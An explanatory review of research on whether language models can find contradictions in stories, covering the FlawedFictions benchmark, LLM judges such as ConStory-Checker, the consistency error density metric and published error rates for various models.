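Errors may be harder to notice in longer stories partly because more pairs of sentences could contradict each other. A story of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At 20 words to a sentence, an average story in the short set has about 37 sentences and 666 pairs, while one in the long set has about 135 sentences and 9,045 pairs.

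Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate rose from 0.31 on short stories to 0.64 on long ones. If each of these pairs had carried the same small, independent risk of a false alarm, the rate on long stories would have been 1 − 0.69^13.6, or more than 0.99. The models were therefore not going through the pairs one at a time. They probably pick out a few suspicious passages as they read and consider only those. That keeps false alarms below what the number of pairs would predict, but it also means the models miss contradictions that never look suspicious.

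### What more reasoning changed

Ahuja and colleagues tried several ways of giving models more time to reason, which might help if a model fails because it considers too few possibilities. The results were mostly disappointing.

Raising o1's effort setting from low to high barely changed its CEEval-Full score, which went from 0.65 to 0.64. On the short stories, the same change raised o3-mini's recall from 0.17 to 0.57 and the share of planted errors it located from 0.12 to 0.25, but it also raised false alarms from about 7% of the sound stories to 31%. As a result, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, while its CEEval-Full score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. On the long stories at high effort, o3-mini reported errors more often in sound stories than in flawed ones.

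The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its optional reasoning mode, extended thinking, cut the false alarm rate on short stories from 56% to 41% and raised the share of errors located from 67% to 72%, while recall barely changed. So reasoning can help a model avoid flagging errors that aren't there. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no such mode, did slightly better on CEEval-Full with about a tenth of the output.

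Asking an ordinary model to work step by step also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4o's CEEval-Full score from 0.51 to 0.58 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.67 to 0.59. Adding two worked examples to the instructions, one flawed story and one sound one, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet report errors far too often, including in about four-fifths of the sound stories.

Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settle on a wrong idea early and keep defending it. At high effort, o3-mini wrote over 5,000 tokens per story on average, about five times the length of the story. Spread over 666 pairs of sentences, that is about eight tokens a pair, too few even to name the two sentences, so the model can only use written reasoning to examine clashes it already suspects. Ahuja and colleagues capped the output of reasoning models at 8,192 tokens, so their results don't show how the models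 would perform with a much higher limit.

### A second model as verifier

The verifier is a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions. When the first copy reports an error, the verifier judges whether the error is real. If the verifier rejects the report, the first copy tries again, for up to five attempts in total. The process stops earlier if the verifier accepts a report or the first copy finds no error.

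With the verifier, Claude came very close to the human pattern on the short stories, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.63. Its CEEval-Full score rose only from 0.67 to 0.68, because the verifier rejected correct reports along with incorrect ones. The share of planted errors that Claude located fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

The verifier was much more useful on the long stories. It cut the false alarm rate from 64% to 31%, while the share of planted errors located fell only from 33% to 30%. Without the verifier, Claude reported an error in 77% of the altered long stories but located the planted one in 33%, so more than half of those reports were about something else. On the altered stories, most of the reports that the verifier removed were misplaced in this way. Even so, Claude's CEEval-Full score with the verifier was 0.50, no better than if it had never reported an error.

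A second copy of the same model is also likely to accept some of the first copy's misreadings. The verifier approved the complaint about Halvor's bear and several of the mistakes below.

### Typical mistakes

Ahuja and colleagues read wrong answers from GPT-4o and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the verifier. They sorted the mistakes by type but did not count them.

Some mistakes concern motives. In an Indian tale, a poor woman finds a pearl inside a fish. A merchant offers her as much butter, food and oil as she can carry, for many days to come, in exchange for the pearl. The tale ends with the remark that he was crafty and never kept his promise. GPT-4o missed that the merchant was lying, as Claude did with Halvor, and reported a contradiction between the generous offer and the broken promise.

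Other mistakes come from losing track of who is alive or where someone has been. In a Native American tale, a widow who has lost her husband and seven sons to an evil spirit lives with her daughter and a young son. GPT-4o marked it as an error that the young son comforts her at the end, on the grounds that all her sons were dead. In a ghost story, three men agree to meet at the home of one of them, Holcomb, and go on together to a haunted house. Another of the three, Palmer, never turns up, and the next morning his footprints lead from his lodging straight to the haunted house. Claude marked this as an error because the footprints should have gone to Holcomb's first, and the verifier agreed, although the story states plainly that Palmer did not keep the appointment.

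Claude made a similar mistake about time in "Sleeping Beauty". A countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago he heard from his father, who had heard it from the grandfather, that a princess must sleep in the castle for a hundred years. Claude took this to mean that she had been asleep for only fifty years, and the verifier again approved. But the countryman only heard the story fifty years ago, and the princess could have fallen asleep when his grandfather was young.

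Models also read rules too strictly. In one tale, the birds send Turkey Buzzard to fetch their feathers and tell him not to try on any suit more than once. He tries on several suits once each, but Claude reported a broken promise. In another tale, God sends an oil dealer back to earth because the angels should have brought a different man of the same name. The other man is Kungra, a vegetable seller. Claude objected that the names differ, but the tale never gives the oil dealer's name.

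Finally, some models mistake genre conventions for errors. The clearest case is Claude's objection to Kulloo, the dog who returns from the dead. Before he dies, Kulloo asks to have his head buried with his body, because he will one day save his master's life again. Claude mentioned this request in its answer but still reported an error.

In most of these cases, the model found two passages that would contradict each other on their own but overlooked a third (about the merchant's craftiness, the surviving son or the missed appointment) that reconciles them. The same mistake may help explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so badly on the version of the test with repaired stories, although failed repairs could still account for much of that drop.

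### Registering a clash without reporting it

A model may detect an error in a story and still fail to report it. De Langis and colleagues tested six open models for this using their 25 pairs of near-identical stories, such as the one in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. The models are from the Llama and Qwen families and have between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None was a leading model even when the study appeared.

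De Langis and colleagues first measured how well each model predicts the target sentence. Every model assigned a lower probability to target sentences, such as the cheeseburger order, when they conflicted with the earlier passage. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones. At the end of the target sentence, the probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end of the story, its accuracy was much lower, and close to chance for the smaller models.

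The models' own ratings distinguished coherent from incoherent stories far less well. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, but it still rated the incoherent stories above the neutral mark of 4. Some leniency is fair because the conflicts in these stories are mild. The ratings from the study's two reasoning models had the same weakness, and their written reasoning often objected to harmless details.

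The internal signal may reflect surprise more than contradiction. Probes had more difficulty distinguishing incoherent events from merely unexpected ones. The models were also more sensitive to an event that does not suit its setting, such as rain in the desert, than to a character acting against an established trait. Human readers show no such difference. Facts about deserts can come from a model's training, but the fact that Mary is a vegetarian comes only from the story. Most of the planted errors in FlawedFictions also involve facts found only in the story.

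### Training a model on the test

If the information is partly there, training might teach a model to use it. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, from December 2025, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on FlawedFictions. The model wrote 16 answers for each training story. Each answer scored 1 if its yes or no was right and 0 if it was wrong, and training made the better answers in each group more likely. The 414 stories were split at random into 70% for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the model, and 15% (about 62 stories) for the final test.

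Accuracy on those 62 stories rose from 57%, just above chance, to 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the English majors both scored 76%. LiteReason, the paper's new method, lets the model replace parts of its written reasoning with internal vectors, and it reached 87%. Two earlier methods, which mainly taught the model to compress its existing reasoning, scored between 50% and 54%.

The gain is too large to be luck, even though 62 stories leave a margin of several points either way. It is less clear what the model learned, since it never had to locate the error. When the researchers also rewarded short answers, accuracy rose further, to 92% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 94% with LiteReason. Answers shrank from 400 tokens before training to about 17 and 6 tokens, respectively. Six tokens are roughly enough for the final "yes" or "no" in the required format, with no reasoning.

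The model may have learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's additions by their style, since only the altered stories contain them. Or it may now compare the passages internally, without needing to write out the comparison. This is possible because a probe used by de Langis and colleagues detected a clash in small models from target sentences that were identical in both versions. Style seems the likelier explanation for most of the gain, given how far a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed everything else without writing out any reasoning.

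Ahuja and colleagues have released a version of the test that can be used to tell whether a model relies on style or compares passages. Its error-free stories are complete rewrites by GPT-4 Turbo. A model that relies on style should fail on this version, while one that compares passages should still do well.

The same training helped Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, much less, raising its accuracy from 33% to 65%. A score of 33% on a yes-or-no test is worse than guessing, which suggests that the untrained model often gave no answer. It wrote 1,710 tokens on average, and if its limit was the 2,048 tokens that the paper gives for LiteReason, it probably often reached the limit before answering. In that case, part of the improvement came from learning to answer within the limit.

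### Newer models

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published FlawedFictions scores for the leading models of 2026, so their ability to find planted errors in stories is unmeasured. The low scores from early 2025 are not evidence that these models would fail. Researchers already rely on newer models to look for errors in stories. Li and colleagues, for example, use o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to check long machine-written stories.

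The closest result for a stronger model comes from non-fiction. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had financial experts insert one inconsistency by hand into each of 375 test documents. Most are financial and economic reports, and 75 are non-fiction books. Creating and reviewing each inconsistency took two hours on average. The median document has 35,000 tokens (roughly 26,000 words), about ten times the length of the average FlawedFictionsLong story. The model has to list every inconsistency it can find and succeeds if the list includes the inserted one.

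OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies. On the much shorter stories of FlawedFictionsLong, o1 had found 12% of the planted errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47%. The comparison is rough, since 204 of the 375 inconsistencies are numeric, such as a total that does not match its column, and a model can check a sum without understanding anyone's motives. GPT-5 could also list several candidates per document, and gave about three. Still, the result is good evidence that models can find contradictions in texts longer than a fairy tale, although performance fell as documents grew longer.

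GPT-5 also found inconsistencies that nobody had planted. It made 196 suggestions on 50 computational linguistics papers, and Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of them (69%) to be real mistakes. If published tales contain natural errors at a similar rate, a model as strong as GPT-5 would lose points on FlawedFictions for reporting them.

For fiction, there are only scattered results on an easier task, checking a passage against a supplied list of facts. In February 2026, NC Bench (2026) tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with a list of five facts. The model found 70% of the violations with 80% precision. Another run that month tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, then a new model, on a text with no violations. It scored 50% for correctly answering that there were none and 12.5% for not inventing any. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence of how well either model performs in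 general. But the second run suggests that false alarms, the main weakness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, were still a problem for at least one new model a year later.

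## Can a model be trusted to count the contradictions in a long story?

Researchers know where they planted an error in a story, but to measure how often models contradict themselves, someone has to read the models' own stories and count the errors. Researchers who want to compare dozens of models on thousands of stories give that job to an LLM judge. Li and colleagues used one called ConStory-Checker, so their results depend on how many real errors it misses and how many false ones it reports.

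### From suspect passages to a report

ConStory-Checker runs on o4-mini and works in four stages.

1. The judge scans the story with separate instructions for each of the five error categories and extracts passages that might conflict with something. For appearance mismatches, for example, the instructions tell it to look for hair that changes colour and scars that come and go.
2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
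3. For every contradiction, it explains the conflict, quotes both passages with their positions, and names the type of error.
4. It writes the results to a file with fixed fields, so that a program can count them.

The quotations let anyone check the judge's work. Li and colleagues print five sample detections, one from each category. Two look sound. In one, Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". In the other, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", although the grandmother gave the books away in the late 1970s.

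The other three are doubtful. A narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later tells someone that it has been about six years. The first statement puts the start around 1990, so six years is correct if the conversation takes place in 1996. The judge took it to mean ten years of hitchhiking. Another narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and later describes a night when the house was "alive with anticipation". The sentence begins "It happened on a night when", so it is probably a memory from before the house fell into ruin. The last example is a supposed shift between third and first person, in a passage where the narrator watches a friend, Froshi, break down and remarks that the cabin trembled under his grief. A first-person narrator can describe both.

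Something elsewhere in these stories may make the three errors real. On the quoted evidence alone, though, an editor would probably reject them.

### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues divide by length. For a story with e reported errors and w words, the consistency error density (CED) is

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

A model's CED is the average error density of its stories, and lower is better. For example, suppose a model writes five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 reported errors. Their densities are 2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0 errors per 10,000 words, so the model's CED is 7.17/5, or 1.43. Li and colleagues use the same example but get 1.83, because they divide the six errors by the total of 32,800 words, contrary to their own definition.

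The two methods can give very different results. LongAlign-13B, a small open model from 2024, averaged 0.20 reported errors and 1,624 words per story, or 1.23 errors per 10,000 words. Its published CED is 3.66, so the published scores evidently use the definition, not the illustration. About nine in ten of this model's stories are under 1,000 words, and one error in a 500-word story gives that story a CED of 20.

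CED also depends on whether it counts individual errors or error subtypes. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, report that the code released with ConStory-Checker counts the subtypes that have at least one error. If a heroine's eyes change colour three times and her surname changes twice, the story has five contradictions but only two subtypes. Wan and Chen call the score based on individual errors "instance CED" and the score based on subtypes "subtype CED".

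Under either version, an error-free story of 800 words scores the same as an error-free one of 8,000. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each prompt by w/(1 + e). This second score rewards length so heavily that a 10,000-word story with one error, which scores 5,000, beats an error-free story of 4,000 words.

### Validation on planted errors

To test the judge, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 per category. Two professional web novelists independently searched the same stories, and the table shows the average of their results.

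| Category | Judge's recall | Judge's precision | Novelists' recall | Novelists' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.605 | 0.960 | 0.242 | 0.891 |
| Factual and detail consistency | 0.625 | 0.845 | 0.068 | 0.841 |
| Narrative and style | 0.350 | 0.921 | 0.090 | 0.586 |
| Timeline and plot logic | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.203 | 0.463 |
| World-building and setting | 0.570 | 0.912 | 0.090 | 0.686 |
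| All | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.139 | 0.660 |

The judge's overall F1 is 0.678. Its weakest category, narrative and style, contains few continuity errors in the strict sense. Without that category, its recall is 0.60 (480/800) and its precision is 0.88.

Li and colleagues give the novelists an F1 of 0.281 and a recall of 17.1% in the text, but 0.229 and 13.9% in the table. Most likely, the text gives the scores of the better of the two novelists and the table gives their average. If one found 171 errors and the other 106, the average would be 138.5, which is the number in the table.

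The comparison with the novelists is weak evidence of what a careful human reader can find. They were paid one dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, which is 4.8 minutes per story at eight hours a day. In that time, they were supposed to read the story in full and, for every error, copy out both passages, choose a category and subtype, and explain the conflict. Stories by the same Qwen model averaged 5,424 words in the main experiment. If the test stories were about as long, reading all 200 once at 250 words a minute would take 72 hours. Two full days have only 48, so the novelists must have skimmed. The English majors who read FlawedFictions had about three times as long for much shorter stories, and their recall was far higher.

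The judge's own scores are also uncertain, because a model told to plant an error doesn't always succeed. When Ahuja and colleagues had people check the errors planted for FlawedFictions, about 30% failed, even after GPT-4o had screened them. Li and colleagues describe no such check and treat all 1,000 insertions as real errors. If 300 of them weren't, and the judge's 550 hits were all correct, its true recall would be 550/700, or 0.79. But a judge may also mistake a failed insertion for a real contradiction, because it was written to look like one, and the test would then count a false alarm as a hit. The planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot, since a model wrote them deliberately.

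Precision is the more serious problem. Of the judge's 622 reports, 72 matched no planted error. In the main experiment, the judge reported 0.27 errors per story in ordinary stories by the same Qwen model, so one would expect about 54 reports in 200 stories even without planted errors. The judge might therefore have made most of the 72 reports anyway. Some may be natural errors and others false alarms, but nobody sorted them. The precision of 0.884 mainly reflects how many errors were planted. A count of natural errors depends on the precision of the other reports, which is unknown.

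### Longer stories, fewer errors per word

CED corrects for a story's length only if the judge's count of contradictions grows in proportion to that length. Li and colleagues found that it roughly does for stories of up to about 10,000 words. Wan and Chen, who wanted to measure much longer stories, found that the count does not stay proportional. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complete stories that an early version of their writing agent had written from 20 prompts.

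| Story length in words | Contradictions reported | Instance CED | Subtypes reported | Subtype CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

The stories became five times as long, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions. The number reported per page therefore halved from novella to novel, but that alone doesn't show that the agent made fewer mistakes per page.

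Subtype CED fell partly because there are only 19 subtypes. Even a perfect judge could never give a 100,000-word story a subtype CED above 1.9, while a 10,000-word story could reach 19. Instance CED has no such ceiling, yet it fell by half too. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge cannot list every contradiction in a text that long. Nobody counted the errors in these stories by hand, so the writing may have improved with length, but that would be surprising because each new chapter has more earlier facts to contradict.

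Li and colleagues' judge, o4-mini, may have had a similar problem with much shorter texts. If any two points in a story were equally likely to clash, the later one would lie, on average, two-thirds of the way through. They give positions for seven subtypes, and in six of them the later passage lies on average between 34% and 49% of the way through. (The seventh, confusion of narrative perspective, usually involves two neighbouring passages.) Models may contradict themselves less towards the end, or o4-mini may search the second half less thoroughly. If o4-mini is searching less thoroughly, the CED for models that write long stories is too low.

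### Checking only the ending

Wan and Chen solve the length problem by asking the judge to check about 10,000 words of every story. They insert a marker near the end and tell the judge to report a contradiction only if its later passage comes after the marker. The earlier passage may come from anywhere in the story. The marker goes before the last seven chapters of a 20,000-word story, the last five of a 50,000-word story and the last four of a 100,000-word story. In a 10,000-word story, the judge checks every chapter. Wan and Chen then divide the number of contradictions reported by the number of words after the marker to get the density.

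Suppose a character in a 100,000-word novel is an only child in chapter 2, mentions a sister in chapter 20, and visits her in chapter 39. The judge should ignore the contradiction between chapters 2 and 20 because chapter 20 comes before the marker, but it should report the visit in chapter 39.

The resulting figure is the error rate at the end of a story, which helps show whether a writer loses track as the story grows but is not a count for the whole book. By this method, the finished version of the agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its writer, had an instance CED of 7.2 at 100,000 words. If the rest of the book were like its ending, the judge would find more than 70 contradictions. In the early trial with complete stories, the judge reported about nine. The comparison is rough because both the agent and the instructions changed between the two measurements, but a gap that large is hard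 to explain by differences in writing quality.

The method doesn't suit one subtype, abandoned plot elements, because the judge has to search the whole story to find an omission. Wan and Chen still divide the number of these errors by the number of words in the window alone, so the subtype counts for more as stories get longer. When GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, wrote the stories, abandoned plot elements rose from 15% of all reported errors at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

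The exact size of the window matters too. For one of the systems Wan and Chen compared with their own agent, the last seven chapters of a 20,000-word story came to only 9,300 words, against 10,500 for the agent. They used the last eight chapters of that system's story instead, because a smaller window would have raised the system's CED and made their agent look better by comparison.

The wording of the prompt has a much larger effect. In another trial, Wan and Chen ran the judge twice on 20 stories of 10,000 words, using the same instructions, which refer to a marker. They put the marker before the first chapter in one run and left it out in the other, so strictly speaking the judge had nothing to check in the second case. The judge raised nearly three times as many alerts with the marker in place. When Wan and Chen checked all the alerts by hand, about the same share was correct in both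 runs, but the run with the marker found about 91% of all the confirmed errors and the run without it about 38%.

That is good evidence for the version with the marker, although the 91% is a share of the errors that either run found, not of all the errors in the stories. The run without the marker produced a list of contradictions, a fair share of them genuine, and without the other run nobody would have known how much was missing. Any count of this kind could be incomplete in the same way.

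### Can the judge remember 90,000 words?

Even with a short window, the judge has to keep track of everything that came before it. If it lost track of earlier text, long stories would again seem to have fewer contradictions than they do. Wan and Chen tested this by inserting pairs of contradictory statements into 120 of the agent's stories, 30 at each of the four lengths. The second statement was always inside the window. The first was just before the window, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter, up to 101,000 words away. Each pair contained a unique string that appeared exactly twice in the story, so a program could check whether the judge had reported the pair.

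DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 pairs, 119 of them in the right category, and distance made no difference. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge had found 93% of such errors at 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% at 50,000 to 100,000. Judges have clearly improved since early 2025, when o1 missed most of the planted errors even in fairy tales, but the two tests differ greatly in difficulty. Wan and Chen concede that the statements they inserted are blunt and conspicuous, and the repeated string may help the judge connect them. The result shows that the judge can recall a fact from 100,000 words earlier when something draws attention to it, but not that it would notice a contradiction in an incidental detail, such as which peg a dead character's coat hangs on.

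Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other. The judge falsely reported 25% of them as a contradiction of the type under test. It reported 79% as an error of some kind, mostly a shift in style. The reports about style are understandable, since the inserted sentences were foreign to the text. With only 24 pairs, the true rate of falsely reported contradictions could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.

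In the same test, the judge filed a single planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. Wan and Chen take this as a reason to prefer subtype CED as the more cautious measure. It is more cautious when several reports fall under one subtype, but it still counts an error four times when the judge files it under four subtypes. Their advice to treat the scores as a diagnostic, backed by quotations, rather than as an exact number of errors seems right.

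Studies of judges on other long texts provide only indirect evidence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared LLM judges with human experts on texts averaging 9,250 tokens. Averaged over all models and settings, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best combination reached 67%. On creative writing, where judges picked the better of two pieces, agreement was 58%, against 50% for guessing. The study doesn't measure whether judges miss errors in very long texts, although Wan and Chen cite it to support that claim. Its judges scored and ranked texts but never had to list contradictions, and on creative writing they did no worse with longer pieces.

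Its more relevant result is that giving judges a reference answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 82% when they had to decide whether the final answer of a long analysis was correct. A continuity judge's situation is between having a reference answer and not having one, because the story contains the facts it needs, but the judge has to find them first. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026), which covers medical, legal and academic texts, found that strong judges still struggle with subtle reasoning errors in long contexts.

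### Why scores from different studies don't compare

Li and colleagues report a CED of 0.113 for GPT-5, the best result in their study. Wan and Chen report a subtype CED of 5.428, 48 times as high, for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna when it writes a whole story in one go.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Average story length in words | 9,050 | 9,721 |
| Prompts | 2,000 of four kinds | 100, all for free invention from a minimal plot |
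| Judge | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Instructions to the judge | original | rewritten, with a marker |
| CED | 0.113 | 5.428 (subtypes), 7.961 (instances) |

Neither length nor the choice of prompts explains the gap. The stories are about equally long, and GPT-5's CED was 0.11 on the prompts for free invention alone. If Li and colleagues used the code they released, both figures count subtypes, so the counting method doesn't explain the gap either.

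The two models may differ, but hardly by that much. LongAlign-13B had the worst CED of the systems Li and colleagues tested, at 3.66. If the two scales were the same, an OpenAI model from 2026 would contradict itself more often than a 13-billion-parameter model from 2024. Most of the gap must come from the judge and its instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a marker reports far more errors than o4-mini did, including more real ones and probably more false ones, and it often reports the same error several times.

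Scores from a single study are easier to compare because the same judge scores every system. A judge that misses half the errors in every story still puts the systems in the right order. The order goes wrong if the judge treats some systems differently, for instance by missing more errors in longer stories or by favouring prose from its own family of models. Wan and Chen raise the second possibility, since their judge and one of their two writing models both come from DeepSeek. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Luna would require giving both sets of stories to the same judge with the same instructions, then checking a sample of its reports by hand.

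## How often do models contradict themselves in the stories they write?

A judge that misses many errors can still show which models make more of them, if it checks every model's stories the same way. In March 2026, Li and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind, ConStory-Bench. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

They made the prompts by having o4-mini rewrite stories and writing requests from seven public collections. The 751 generation prompts give only a minimal plot, and the 432 continuation prompts give an opening. Another 422 expansion prompts outline the whole plot, and 395 completion prompts specify the beginning and the ending. One generation prompt is for a story about a dog who has to give up table scraps for a strict diet. One expansion prompt describes a shift manager at a pizza restaurant in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery,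 meets a bull moose and gets no tip.

The table shows six of the models. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M1-80k are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | CED | Average words | Reported errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
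| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

(The Gemini row is uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a CED of 0.302 and 5,091 words, and gives 0.305 to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

GPT-5 averaged 0.09 reported errors per story, so at least nine in ten of its stories had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories were almost the same length but had four times as many reported errors. The counts come from o4-mini, and the true numbers may be quite different. Li and colleagues didn't score any stories by human writers, so these results can't show whether GPT-5 makes fewer errors than a novelist.

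### Models that write too little

GPT-4o had as few reported errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were less than a sixth of the minimum length. A 1,200-word story introduces few facts and leaves little room to contradict them. CED corrects for this by dividing errors by length, and GPT-4o's CED was six times as high as GPT-5's.

The correction for length may be too small, because the number of pairs of statements grows roughly with the square of a story's length. If every pair were equally likely to contradict each other, doubling the length would double CED, so a model could lower its CED by writing shorter stories.

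Li and colleagues found slower growth than that, with errors increasing roughly linearly with length. The correlation between errors and length was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The DeepSeek figure almost certainly describes averages over groups of stories of similar length, because at least 84% of its stories had no reported error, and a correlation across individual stories could hardly be so high with that many zeros.

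Neither correlation shows that length causes errors. A prompt with many characters may lead to both a longer story and more mistakes. To separate the effect of length from that of the prompt, researchers would have to request stories of several lengths from the same prompt. Wan and Chen did this, but only with systems that keep notes on the story as they write.

Some later studies control the length instead. *ConWriter* (2026) uses 20 of the ConStory-Bench prompts and requires every story to reach the minimum length. Wan and Chen accept a story only if its length is within 20% of the 10,000-word target. GPT-5.6 Luna met that condition on 74% of its first attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 21%, so some 2026 models still often miss a requested length.

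### Scores for newer models

All the models in the table are from 2024 or 2025. *MUSE* (September 2026), a paper about a writing system, also reports scores for four newer models that wrote without the system. The models wrote from 38 of the ConStory-Bench prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the stories.

| Model | CED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 |
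| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 |

If these stories were about 9,000 words long, GPT-5.5 had two or three reported errors in total across the 38 stories, and GPT-5.4 had about seven. These counts are too small to rank the two models with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own stories and gave them the worst score, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

Wan and Chen's judge flagged far more errors. Their scores work out to about eight contradictions per story for GPT-5.6 Luna and about nine for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the stories were nearly the same length as GPT-5's. Most of that difference must come from the judge and its instructions, for the reasons given in the previous section.

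A small check by human readers gives a figure in between. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read 36 stories that three writing systems produced from 12 of the prompts. They confirmed five types of error in total, or about one for every seven stories. The automatic judge reported eight, of which the readers confirmed four, and it missed one that they found. Its precision on these natural errors, which the test with planted errors could not measure, was therefore 50%, but with only eight reports the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The readers may also have overlooked errors, as the English majors did in much shorter stories.

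Published figures for recent models range from less than one error in ten stories to eight or nine in every story. The true rate is probably well inside that range, since o4-mini misses many errors and Wan and Chen's judge often reports the same error several times. There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of December 2026.

### Which facts go wrong

Most of the errors that Li and colleagues counted were in factual details and timelines. These two categories make up between 79% and 89% of the total for each of the six models in the first table. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, made 0.224 factual errors and 0.128 timeline errors per 10,000 words, but only 0.017 characterization errors.

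The judge's lower detection rate for narrative and style errors doesn't explain this pattern. In the test with planted errors, o4-mini found 35% of the errors in that category and about 60% in every other category. Even if the true number of style errors were twice as high, they would still be rare for these models.

A more likely explanation is that stories contain so many details of this kind. Names, ages, colours and times of day appear on almost every page, while a story may state a rule of magic once and apply it twice. Models may therefore be no worse at keeping an eye colour consistent than a rule. To find out, someone would have to divide the number of errors about each kind of fact by the number of times that kind of fact comes up again.

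The kind of prompt matters too. Generation prompts, which leave the most to invent, had the highest CED for 21 of the 33 systems tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67 on them and 0.39 on continuation prompts. GPT-5 was an exception, with 0.19 on completion prompts and 0.11 on generation prompts. Completion prompts fix the ending, which may have made it harder for GPT-5 to adapt the plot to what had already happened.

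Some categories of error also tend to occur in the same stories. Factual errors and characterization errors had the strongest correlation, at 0.304. Li and colleagues suggest a shared underlying failure, but longer stories have more errors of every kind, which alone would produce some correlation.

### Where in the story

Li and colleagues recorded where in the story both passages of each contradiction appear. Excluding confusion of narrative perspective, the passage that establishes the fact appears on average 20% to 24% of the way through, and the passage that contradicts it appears 34% to 49% of the way through.

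These averages need correcting because the judge sometimes labelled the earlier passage as the contradiction. If the contradiction always came second, the gap between the two average positions would equal the average distance between the passages. For geographical contradictions, the gap is 18.8 points but the average distance is 31.0. The later of two positions a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2, so the average positions of the earlier and later passages can be calculated from the published figures. Across these six subtypes, the earlier passage averages between 14% and 21% of the way through the story and the later one between 40% and 51%, so facts are set early and contradicted around the middle.

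Geographical contradictions and contradictory dates have the longest gaps between the conflicting passages, at 31.0% and 29.7% of the story's length. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,700 words, the length of an average story in FlawedFictionsLong. Li and colleagues conclude that models need better long-range memory to avoid these errors.

The distances alone are weak evidence that models forget earlier facts. Two points placed at random in a story are on average a third of its length apart, so a distance of 30% is close to what chance would produce. For confused names and mismatched quantities, the distance is 23% to 24%, which is shorter than chance would produce. If distance made models forget, they would be more likely to contradict a fact the longer ago it was established. Testing this would require counting the facts that models repeated correctly after the same distance, but Li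 and colleagues recorded only the failures.

The results for single models are even weaker. For GPT-5, the average positions of world-building errors involving geography and broken rules are based on only about five errors in nearly 2,000 stories.

### Uncertainty where the errors are

When an LLM writes, it gives each possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

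H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08 bits, because the choice is almost certain. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits.

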